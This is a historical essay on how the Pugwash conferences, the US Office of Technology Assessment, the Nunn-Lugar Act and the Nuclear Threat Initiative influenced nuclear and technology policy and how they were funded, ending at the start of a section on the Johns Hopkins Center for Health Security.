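Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his opposition to nuclear weapons, according to a passage from Rubinson's survey that Karnofsky quotes. They probably influenced him through two of his advisers, Georgii Arbatov and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had taken part in Pugwash.

Gorbachev made the decisions himself, so his word counts for more than a participant's. But he was talking to the man most closely identified with Pugwash and had good reason to be generous. His advisers also had many other sources of ideas, and the arms race heavily burdened a weak Soviet economy. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the anti-nuclear movement as a whole, which included Pugwash and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' organisation that was also active in the Soviet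 Union. Nobody has found a way to separate Pugwash's effect from these other influences.

### The charge that Pugwash served Moscow

In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report that portrayed the conferences as Soviet propaganda and the American participants as dupes. The charge had some basis. The Soviet authorities decided which Soviet and Czechoslovak scientists could attend, and Pugwash's positions on testing and disarmament were often close to those of the Soviet Communist Party. China's Communist Party also selected its country's delegates and told them what line to take.

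Historians of the Soviet group give a more mixed picture. Fabian Lüscher, in Kraft and Sachse's collection, describes scientists who were loyal both to the party and to their foreign colleagues. They promoted official positions but also used the conferences to keep up contacts abroad, and after 1964 they found more ways to set their own agenda. Krige points out that Western participants had ties to their governments too. Wiesner needed no instructions because he could be counted on to present the views under discussion in Washington.

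These ties also made the method work. A Soviet scientist whom the Kremlin distrusted could have spoken more freely, but he would have had nobody to report to. On missile defence, the Americans changed Soviet minds. Some Soviet hawks even accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

Dodd's report did little harm while Kennedy was president. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, was more afraid of seeming soft on communism and did not want scientists shaping national security policy. Kennedy had sent greetings to earlier meetings, but in September 1964 Johnson's administration declined to send any to the conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia.

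The organisers then made matters worse by announcing in a press release that a working group at Karlovy Vary had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, complained that the conference had endorsed Soviet policies and doubted that the exercise was useful. Bernard Feld, who chaired the American group, replied that an occasional small propaganda advantage was worth conceding to talk to some of Eastern Europe's most influential scientists. His defence of the private talks was reasonable, but the organisers could have held them without issuing the statement. Publicly taking sides annoyed the officials whom the American group needed to reach.

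### Limits of the evidence

Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, identifies three obstacles to research: the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated and it has no central archive. Historians have to work from the papers of individual scientists and from national collections, and many of the relevant government documents are still secret.

Participants also wrote much of the early history. Rotblat published an official account in 1962, after the organisers decided they needed a "true history" to counter Eaton's claim to be the founder. The usual figure of 22 scientists at the first conference leaves out Eric Burhop, a left-leaning Australian physicist whom the organisers did not count because they wanted the meeting to look more politically moderate.

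Rubinson wrote his survey for a project funded by philanthropists who wanted to learn from past giving. Good Ventures' *Urban Institute — History of Philanthropy Project* records a grant of $265,833, made in December 2017 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for the whole series of reviews and case studies. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, found the case for Pugwash's influence fairly strong, but noted that he had not examined a detailed case study.

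Karnofsky concluded that Pugwash may have reduced the risk of nuclear war for very little money, most of it from philanthropists. The $50,000 that the American group wanted in 1963 was worth about $410,000 in 2019. But philanthropists now give far more than they did in the 1960s, and Karnofsky found it hard to imagine that an influential series of conferences between top scientists would struggle to raise that much today. He thought donors should perhaps not expect to find similar bargains.

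The second lesson is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of philanthropic money was only part of Pugwash's problem. The Ford Foundation could easily have afforded to help in 1960 but refused, partly for political reasons. Donors today could be just as wary of paying for private talks with a rival power, however much money they have.

### Pugwash today

Pugwash still holds conferences and smaller private meetings, mainly on nuclear weapons and regional conflicts, and still relies on grants, donations and help from its hosts. It registered with the United Nations in 1991, after resisting the step for decades, and only then gained formal standing as an international non-governmental organisation. In 1966 its Italian members founded a school on disarmament, which has run courses for more than 50 years, including many seminars in China.

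## The Office of Technology Assessment of the US Congress

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies and stopped funding it in 1995. The office received an annual budget from Congress, whereas the Pugwash scientists had to look for donors almost every year. It published about 750 studies and background papers. Its main reports set out options for Congress without recommending one.

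### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s the executive branch asked Congress to pay for large scientific programmes that few members could judge. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history updated in 2020, quotes both men. Peter Blair, who wrote a book about the office, sees its creation as part of a wider effort by Congress to reassert itself against President Nixon.

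Some members objected that Congress already employed researchers and auditors who could do the work for less. Congress created the office despite their objection in 1972, but opponents made the same argument again in 1995.

### How the law built the office

The Technology Assessment Act required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. In practice, technology assessment meant working out what a technology might do, comparing it with the alternatives and reporting the findings early enough for Congress to change course.

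A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with three members from each party in each chamber, so winning an election did not give a party a majority on the board. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the board's chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The chair of any committee could request an assessment, either on their own or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start one, and so could the director after consulting the board. A separate council, mainly of outside experts, gave advice.

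The office's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, although inflation-adjusted spending peaked in 1992. From 1985 Congress capped the staff at 143 employees, and the office relied heavily on contractors for specialist knowledge.

### From a request to a report

A full assessment usually took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner, 1984), a paper critical of the office written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The office completed 15 to 20 assessments a year.

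Committees formally requested studies, sometimes on subjects that the office's staff had suggested to their aides. Once the board approved a request, a small team planned the study and contracted out large parts of it. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, drawn from science, industry, labour and consumer groups, usually met three times to criticise the work. As many as 100 outsiders might review the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but had to explain its responses to the director and the board before they approved the report.

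The office also published background papers, which were shorter and did not need the board's approval. Any member of Congress could ask for one.

Listing options without recommending one suited a Congress whose members disagreed about goals. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted the office with the National Academies, which bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do. He argued that many members would rather see the advantages and drawbacks of each option and decide for themselves. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, objected that this approach still involves value judgements, because somebody has to choose the questions and decide which effects matter.

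### The crisis of 1977

The office took years to win the trust of both parties. By 1977 its first director had resigned, and critics were accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of running it for his own purposes. Marjorie Holt, a Republican on the board, resigned over Kennedy's influence. Some board members had their own aides working inside the office. Congress cut the office's budget, and its second director lasted less than a year.

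Erica Goldman describes the office's recovery in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The board stopped involving itself in hiring and the choice of advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep the office out of party quarrels, but missile defence soon made that difficult.

### Three reports on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research that might remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included work on lasers and other weapons in space. Gibbons's staff expected Congress to ask about it and commissioned a background paper from Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became defence secretary. The paper cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend without the board's approval. Two members of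 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, one from each party, asked the office to publish it in time for a hearing in April 1984.

*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) examined weapons meant to hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. America's newest missile burned for about three minutes. Engineers could build one that burned out in less than a minute if they accepted a 25 per cent smaller payload. It would burn out inside the atmosphere, where some beam weapons could not reach it. The Soviet Union could respond by building such missiles or by attacking the defence's satellites. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of" national policy. He treated a partial defence separately because it might protect some American missiles from a first strike.

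Gibbons read long passages aloud at the hearing. Opponents of the programme then cited the paper as the office's official verdict, although the board had not approved it.

The Defense Department asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, alleging numerous errors. He sent it to three reviewers: Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate in physics; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Pentagon official who became defence secretary in 1994. All three advised him to keep it, and he did. Warner objected that the reviewers were all unsympathetic to missile defence, though he gave evidence of this only for Townes. One senator asked the FBI to investigate whether Carter had revealed secrets, but it declined. Another took the matter to the Senate Ethics Committee. Before the paper came out, Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, had worried that taking on such partisan subjects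 might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

The full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, followed in September 1985, at the request of the House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees. Its 21-member advisory panel included Carter and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed a letter criticising Carter's paper. The report described five possible research programmes, from early deployment of existing technology to slower research on a smaller budget, but did not recommend any of them.

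Congress ordered a further study in a spending law for fiscal year 1986, directing the office to examine whether the proposed defence could work and survive an attack. The accompanying committee report added software to the study. The office delivered a classified version in August 1987. The public version did not come out until May 1988, because the Defense Department was slow to clear it and refused to release three chapters on how an enemy might defeat the system.

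The most damaging finding concerned software. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) judged that there was a significant chance of "catastrophic failure", defined as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance. Large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after long use and repeated correction, but a missile defence would have to work the first time it was used in a real war. Officials in the missile defence programme replied that they could test the software adequately and that the military had deployed earlier systems without complete tests.

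Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former member of Congress, later defended the office, arguing that it had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed.

The reports clearly became part of the debate, but their effect on spending is less clear. During the programme's first four years, Congress gave it much less money than its planned experiments required. The first two reports may have encouraged this restraint, but members also had other reasons to object, including the programme's cost and its conflict with the 1972 missile defence treaty. The best evidence of the office's influence is that Congress ordered a third report after reading the first two, which were controversial.

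### The closure in 1995

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government. The bill that funded Congress also funded the office, so closing the office let the new majority cut Congress's own costs first. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the bill, called the closure "legislative rightsizing".

Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save most of the office by moving it into the Congressional Research Service. His plan would have cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs and its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The House adopted such a transfer, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's report, though the Congressional Research Service writes that the amendment failed. The Senate committee opposed a merger because it expected the research service to suffer. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the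 office, and its funding ended in February 1996. Full closure saved about $15 million a year more than Houghton's plan would have, a tiny part of federal spending.

Critics made three main complaints about the office itself:

- **Its reports were slow.** Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that they often arrived well after Congress had decided. This was a fair criticism of studies that took 18 months or more, since each Congress lasts only two years. But the staff also gave briefings and testimony, and some subjects, including missile defence, remained undecided for years.
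- **It duplicated other agencies.** Packard argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do the same work. Later events weakened his case. The auditor published its first technology assessment only in 2002 and had produced 16 by April 2020, about as many as the old office completed in a year.
- **It was biased.** A 2004 article in The New Atlantis gave this belief as the most significant reason why Republicans opposed bringing the office back. The missile defence reports had given conservatives a grievance, although even Warner had found the office's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies.

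### Did neutrality leave the office without defenders?

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the office stayed neutral in order to survive. In his account, experts' behaviour depends on the structure of the institution they serve. A president's adviser can prosper by taking the president's side, but Congress has two parties, two chambers and many committees, and a small office that sided with one group would have given the others a reason to attack it.

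The office's history up to 1994 fits this explanation. It nearly failed when it looked like Kennedy's private staff, and recovered once Gibbons kept it out of party disputes. By 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, two think tanks with different political leanings, had found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. The project attributed this largely to the office's refusal to take firm positions on policy.

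Neutrality did not save the office from closure in 1995. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) calls it an easy choice for cuts and quotes Bimber's observation that its role was less "formalized or institutionalized" than those of its sister agencies. A neutral organisation may give no party a strong reason to defend it.

But neutrality cannot fully explain the closure, because the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Budget Office were also supposed to be neutral, and all three survived. Members routinely relied on them to answer questions, audit federal programmes and estimate what bills would cost. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote long reports on a few subjects, mostly for committee chairs, so a member who had never requested one would lose little if the office closed.

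Goldman likewise blames a lack of demand. She thinks the office earned credibility and legitimacy but never became relevant enough to members' decisions, and that too few of them used it. She supports reviving the office, so she has no obvious reason to understate its popularity. It did have defenders in 1995, including Houghton and Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat. Neutrality probably kept the office open through the 1980s, but it needed more members who would have missed its work.

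### The successor at the Government Accountability Office

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. Instead, it has expanded the work of its auditor, which was renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, which led to a report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. The work stayed small for years afterwards, and in 2004 the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre.

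GAO set up a larger team, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140. The team also audits federal science programmes and gives technical help to committees, so Congress has more than one reason to keep it. In 2018 GAO published a broad assessment of AI, and in 2025 it published one on the environmental and human effects of generative AI.

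In October 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration published a study that Congress had ordered the year before. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and creating a science adviser's office to help committees recruit experts. The number of committee staff had fallen by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, and a better supply of reports would be of limited use if Congress had too few people to read them.

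### A Dutch institute that survived

Several European countries set up their own bodies for technology assessment. The Dutch science minister founded one, now called the Rathenau Institute, in 1986. It belongs to the network of organisations that advise European parliaments, but since 1994 it has been based at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, not in parliament.

This position probably helped it last. Dutch politicians can still cut its funding, but they cannot close it by cutting parliament's own staff. The Flemish Parliament in Belgium abolished the technology institute attached to it from January 2013, and moved the assessment work and several employees to a research organisation. That closure resembles the American one, though two cases are too few to prove the point.

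### The 2026 attempt at revival

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to bring the office back. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for it, but the final spending law included no money for it. The spread of AI has given supporters a new argument. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) both called for a revival in autumn 2026.

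On October 29, 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a House bill to replace the old office with a Congressional Office of Technology. They said Congress needs advice on subjects including AI, fusion energy and biotechnology. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. Scientists and engineers could join it for up to a year while on leave from universities or companies.

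The deadline directly addresses the complaint about slow reports, and quick replies could lead more members to value the office. They would also bring its work closer to what the Congressional Research Service already does and leave staff less time for long studies. Short staff appointments could keep the office's knowledge of AI current, but staff on leave from AI companies would bring conflicts of interest that the office would have to manage.

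The bill specifies no funding. Supporters most recently asked for $6 million, less than a third of the old office's last full budget even before adjusting for inflation. Private donors pay for much of the analysis of AI that reaches Congress, including work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Congress had about two months left to pass the bill when the sponsors introduced it.

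## The Nunn-Lugar Act and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

In November 1991 the US Senate voted to help the Soviet Union secure and destroy its nuclear weapons, less than two weeks after the sponsors of a similar proposal withdrew it. Between the withdrawal and the vote, senators heard a briefing on a study partly funded by charitable foundations. Sam Nunn, one of the senators behind the law, founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001 with the television owner Ted Turner. NTI is a charity that pays part of a project's cost in the hope that governments will pay the rest. It spent $23.2 million in 2025.

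### Two bills in one month

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev in Moscow shortly afterwards. He came home worried about who would control the Soviet Union's roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons if it broke up.

Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House, had proposed $1 billion of humanitarian aid for the Soviet Union. He and Nunn combined their ideas in an amendment to the annual defence bill. It covered humanitarian aid, the storage and dismantling of nuclear and chemical weapons, the conversion of arms factories, the clean-up of military sites and housing for retired missile officers. The White House gave the plan little support, and many members of Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment on November 13.

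Six days later David Hamburg, the president of the Carnegie Corporation, brought several experts to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. They included Ashton Carter, who had written the 1984 missile defence paper for the Office of Technology Assessment and was now at Harvard, and William Perry, who had reviewed that paper. Carter presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study he and his Harvard colleagues had just finished. It explained how Soviet control of nuclear weapons could break down in a revolution, a secession or widespread disorder, and recommended that the United States pay to prevent this. After the meeting, Carter and three Senate aides stayed behind to draft a bill.

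On November 21 Carter repeated his briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators from both parties. Four days later the Senate approved $500 million by 86 votes to 8. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever seen. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on December 12.

### How much the study mattered

Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, compares the failed amendment to the control in an experiment, because many of its provisions reappeared in the law that passed. But a good experiment changes only one thing, and several things differed between these two attempts.

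| | Nunn-Aspin | Nunn-Lugar |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats | A Democrat and a Republican |
| Contents | Broad aid, including weapons work | Mainly weapons work |
| Expert case | Nunn's own arguments | Carter's briefing and the Harvard study |
| Soviet appeals | Under way from late October | Four visitors heard by mid-November |

Lugar's support made it harder to dismiss the plan as a Democratic aid scheme. The narrower plan was also easier for senators to defend as spending on American security. Congress restored the provisions for factory conversion, clean-up and officers' housing the next year, after Nunn, Lugar and other senators visited Russia and Ukraine on a trip that Carnegie subsidised.

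The Soviet visitors may have mattered as much as the study. Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators in late October that his country lacked the buildings and money to store and dismantle its weapons. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law. Mikhailov's appeal was not enough to save Nunn and Aspin's amendment, which they gave up about three weeks later, but it may have prepared senators for Carter's briefing.

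The best evidence that the study had influence comes from Nunn and Lugar themselves. They wrote that their colleagues, once they knew Carter's analysis, agreed that hostility to aid for the Soviet Union "paled in comparison to the dangers". Their account is more believable because they could have kept the credit for themselves. But Nunn needed no persuading, and Carter and Perry recalled that the senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme. Carter also saw some of the bargaining at the breakfast, which Nunn made him swear to keep secret, so the analysis alone did not win over every senator.

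Soskis did not establish how many of the study's proposals reached the bill, or whether the Harvard team could have done the work without foundation money. He thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law anyway, but almost certainly not as fast. The study probably brought the law forward by at least a few weeks, which mattered because Congress was about to leave for the year and the Soviet Union ceased to exist at the end of December.

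The foundations had been paying for such work for years. Carnegie started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave Brookings $5 million over five years. Their grants paid for research and for regular meetings, where Carter and Perry got to know Nunn and Lugar. A former member of Carter's Harvard centre said that without these relationships the ideas might never have reached the politicians. This long preparation may have mattered more than the study itself, though much of the evidence comes from Carnegie or from people who took part.

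In an early critique, the Cato Institute argued that the Nunn-Lugar programme had become a Pentagon bureaucracy and had done relatively little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. By December 2009, according to Lugar's figures, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles. Arms treaties already required Russia to retire many of its weapons, but American money and contractors helped it do so when it could barely pay its scientists.

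### Turner's pledge

By 2000 Nunn had left the Senate. He and Turner, the founder of CNN, began with a six-month study of whether a private organisation could make a meaningful difference in work that belongs mainly to governments, according to NTI (2021). They announced the Nuclear Threat Initiative on January 8, 2001, together with Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary who became its first president. Nunn told reporters that the organisation would emphasise action.

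Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001) reported that NTI would have $250 million to spend over five years. Nunn called $50 million a year "small potatoes" compared with the problem, but thought NTI could find niches and act as a catalyst.

Turner had pledged the money in shares of AOL Time Warner. By October 2002 the shares had lost nearly 80 per cent of their value, a fall that would reduce $250 million to about $50 million, or one year of the planned spending. NTI had already spent about $37 million and was short of cash, according to AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative*. Buffett, then the second-richest person in the United States, promised $2.5 million. Nunn said NTI had basically been using Turner's money until then, and he hoped Buffett's name would attract other donors.

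The search took years. NTI's *Pete Peterson and Warren Buffett to Provide Major Gift* announced that Buffett and Peterson, a co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, had each committed $5 million for 2008 and 2009. NTI used part of the money to help set up the World Institute for Nuclear Security, where people who guard nuclear sites share what works.

Turner stayed interested and remained a co-chair for many years, but NTI was vulnerable because it depended on one donor and, through him, on the share price of one company. It could have avoided the second risk if Turner had sold the shares at the start and given it cash.

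### Acting first at Vinca

Governments have far more money and authority than NTI, so it looks for cases where a small private payment can remove an obstacle. It pays for something that officials cannot or will not fund, then presses governments to complete the work and do the same elsewhere. The clearest early example was at the Vinca Institute, a research centre outside Belgrade, then in Yugoslavia and now in Serbia.

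Vinca held 48 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 per cent. Bleek (2003), in *Project Vinca*, calls this barely enough for one bomb of the simplest design, while the US government said it was enough for two and a half bombs of a more advanced kind. A few armed guards protected the site. Thieves would have had to carry off thousands of pieces of fuel and separate the uranium chemically, but Bleek thought anyone able to build a bomb could manage the chemistry.

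William Potter, who ran a research centre on the spread of nuclear weapons, had lobbied the Clinton administration about Vinca for years. When he asked officials to raise it in the talks that ended the Kosovo war, one left him a message saying he must be "smoking something strong". The opportunity to act came after Slobodan Milosevic, Yugoslavia's leader, lost power in 2000.

Yugoslavia would give up the uranium only if it also got help with 2.4 tons of spent reactor fuel, which was a safety hazard but much less useful to bomb-makers. Debra Cagan, the State Department official who planned the operation, said the US government had no authority to pay for this help. In July 2001 she asked NTI for $5 million and wanted an answer within a week. Turner first asked why the government could not pay. Nunn explained, and NTI's executive committee (Turner, Nunn and Curtis) approved the request during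 a conference call.

The project stalled after the September 11 attacks, and Nunn twice telephoned the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, to keep it going. In February 2002 American negotiators offered Serbia's science minister $700,000 for the uranium. They had orders not to discuss NTI's money, and after two days they left without an agreement. A few days later Laura Holgate, an NTI vice president, met the same minister and promised the $5 million, and they reached an agreement in principle.

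On August 22, 2002, three convoys, two of them decoys, left Vinca for Belgrade airport while 1,200 guards protected the route. The third carried the uranium to a plane bound for Russia, where a nuclear institute was to dilute it until it was no longer usable in a bomb. The State Department spent nearly $3 million, UPI (2002) reported, and the Energy Department helped pay for the dilution.

### Could the government have paid for Vinca?

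NTI's effect at Vinca is easier to see than the Harvard study's effect on Congress. The same minister rejected an offer without NTI's money and accepted one with it days later, and little else had changed. In a statement the next day, NTI (2002) quoted Armitage as calling its efforts "critical to and a major factor in" the deal.

The money may not have had to be private. The State Department fund that paid for much of the operation could legally be spent regardless of any other law, and its staff later told Bleek that the real obstacles were a limited budget and doubts about whether Congress would accept this use of the money. One official said the government could "absolutely" have paid, but probably not in time. In autumn 2002 senior officials assured congressional staff that they had all the authority and money they needed. Such assurances made it harder for NTI to persuade Congress to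 give the departments clearer powers, which would have removed the need for private money in future operations.

The clean-up was slow. By late summer 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body managing it, had spent only about $500,000 of the $7 million that it and NTI had committed. The spent fuel stayed at Vinca until a later operation took it to Russia. NS Energy reported that by then governments and the IAEA were covering nearly all of the $25 million cost, with Serbia paying $11 million and the United States $7 million.

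The United States also began removing uranium from other countries more often. It had carried out similar operations in 1994 and 1998. In September 2003 it paid to remove 14 kilograms from Romania, and officials proposed one removal a year. NTI had hoped for this pattern, but American officials had planned the Romanian operation for years, so the Vinca removal may have had little influence.

### Buffett's match for a fuel bank

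The fuel bank was a larger project, and this time NTI set a condition. Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. The bank would hold a reserve of low-enriched uranium under the IAEA's control. A country that lost its normal supply could buy from the reserve, so it would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, more than 30 countries were considering their first nuclear power station.

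Buffett pledged $50 million for the bank through NTI, on condition that governments contributed $100 million. A matching condition gives officials an argument for contributing that they can use at home, since refusing would also lose the private money. It also protected Buffett from paying towards a bank that lacked the money to be completed. Governments met the condition, and in 2015 Kazakhstan agreed to host the bank.

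| Project | Private money through NTI | Governments and the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Vinca deal, 2002 | Up to $5 million | About $5 million, plus Energy Department help |
| Later removal of Vinca's spent fuel | $0.1 million | $24.9 million |
| Fuel bank | $50 million | At least $100 million |

Buffett's money clearly helped to create the bank, but it is unclear how much governments would have given without the match. It is also hard to tell whether the bank has made the world safer. A guaranteed supply of fuel matters only to a country that fears losing its supply, not to one that wants enrichment for prestige or to keep open the option of a bomb. Some developing countries also feared that richer ones would use the bank as an excuse to restrict their right to enrich uranium. The best sign of success would be a country dropping its plans for an enrichment plant, but such a decision could have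 many causes besides the bank.

### MacArthur leaves the field

Around the end of 2020 the MacArthur Foundation, whose grants had helped lay the groundwork for the Nunn-Lugar Act, decided to stop funding nuclear work. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur had supplied about $15 million, or about a third. MacArthur estimated its own share at about 45 per cent.

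Since 2015 the MacArthur Foundation had treated nuclear weapons as one of its "big bets", time-limited programmes with a review halfway through. It aimed to end the production and stockpiling of material for nuclear weapons. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, an evaluation found no clear path to the programme's goals in the time allowed. The manager in charge still credited grantees with useful policy ideas and keeping talks between rival governments going. MacArthur also had a new president, and the officer who led its nuclear grantmaking had left, so the programme had few defenders inside the foundation.

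MacArthur's earlier success would have had trouble passing the same test. When it gave Brookings $5 million in 1989, nobody could have foreseen that the grant would contribute to a law that depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union. The grant was useful because experts were ready when the crisis came. A time limit can stop a foundation from paying indefinitely for work that achieves nothing, but it is a poor way to judge preparation for events whose timing nobody can predict.

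The MacArthur Foundation made $30 million of closing grants through 2023 to ease its departure. Longview Philanthropy, a newer grantmaker, expected to give about $10 million a year. Toma therefore estimated a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, but thought this figure understated the damage because MacArthur had given large, flexible grants over several years and some of its grantees had few other major funders. She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

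Toma had led an association of peace and security funders and was making a case for new donors. She also wrote before the closing grants ran out, so her figures are a forecast. NTI had been one of MacArthur's largest grantees, but it was in a better position than most because it had other wealthy supporters. Its revenue rose from $14.1 million in 2022 to $19.9 million in 2023.

### NTI's income in 2026

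NTI's income still varies widely from year to year. ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* shows revenue of $41.8 million in 2019 and $12.4 million in 2021. NTI spent more than it received in four of the five years from 2020 to 2024. But it finished 2024 with net assets of $76.4 million, nearly three times that year's spending, so a year of low income is much less dangerous than it was in 2002.

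Individuals supplied 47 per cent of NTI's revenue in 2025, foundations 31 per cent, companies 19 per cent and non-US governments 3 per cent, according to its *2025 Impact Report* (2026). NTI takes no money from the US government, which makes it easier to criticise American policy. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk. Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* lists $68.7 million in grants to NTI between 2019 and 2025. The Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, which Buffett has long funded, gave $21.0 million of that, or 31 per cent. NTI has broadened its funding since Turner's pledge, but it still relies heavily on the Buffett family's fortune.

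Turner died in 2026. Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the US Army, has run NTI since November 2025. NTI has moved closer to ordinary lobbying. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect in April 2025, and NTI spent about $580,000 that year on a new government relations programme. A charity of its size that files the 501(h) form may spend up to $1 million on lobbying.

### Biological and AI programmes

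Biology is now NTI's largest programme, at $4.8 million in 2025. FutureSafe, NTI's programme on AI and other new technologies, spent about $850,000, roughly a fifth of what NTI spent on communications and public education. When it announced the programme, NTI (2025) said FutureSafe would study what AI means for the modernisation of nuclear weapons and develop AI tools to detect secret weapons work.

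Much of NTI's work on AI takes place in its biological programme. At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, it ran a tabletop exercise in which officials and experts responded to a simulated pandemic caused by a virus that extremists had engineered using AI. The participants judged this kind of misuse a plausible near-term risk and called for more research on safeguards. Nunn himself played the US president in a 2001 exercise about smallpox.

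NTI then launched the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together AI companies, biologists and policymakers. In summer 2026 the forum added a group, run with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, that is trying to standardise tests of what AI models can do in biology. NTI also led an American delegation to China in 2025 for its first in-person talks there on biological risks since 2018. The two sides called for compulsory screening of DNA orders, which only governments can impose.

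NTI helped develop free software that DNA companies can use to screen their orders. Researchers have since shown that AI can redesign harmful proteins so that screening software misses them (NTI, 2026). A joint effort to fix this raised the detection rate to 72 per cent on average, and to 97 per cent for the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

NTI and the software company Lattice Automation have built a prototype to help with the rest. It records how a designer produced or changed a DNA sequence and adds a digital signature, so that a company receiving the order can see where the design came from. The prototype costs little compared with a national screening system, much as NTI's $5 million was small compared with the full cost of cleaning up Vinca. It will be useful only if software makers attach the records and DNA companies check them, and some may not do so until a government requires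 it.

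## The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its crisis exercises

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studies how to prevent and respond to epidemics and biological attacks. D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded it in 1998. The centre is best known for its tabletop exercises, staged crises in which participants play officials and make decisions as events unfold. In the Dark Winter exercise of June 2001, Sam Nunn played a US president facing a smallpox attack. By the end of that November, the government had arranged to have enough smallpox vaccine for every American.

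### Two universities

In the 1990s Henderson attended federal meetings on preparing for terrorism and found police, firefighters and arms control specialists, but no doctors or public health officials. He hoped a university would take up the problem. When none did, he set up the Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies at Johns Hopkins, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. He wanted at least three such centres in the country, but Harvard told him it lacked the expertise and leadership. Tara O'Toole, a doctor and former analyst at the Office of Technology Assessment, joined him for what she thought would be a temporary, part-time job.

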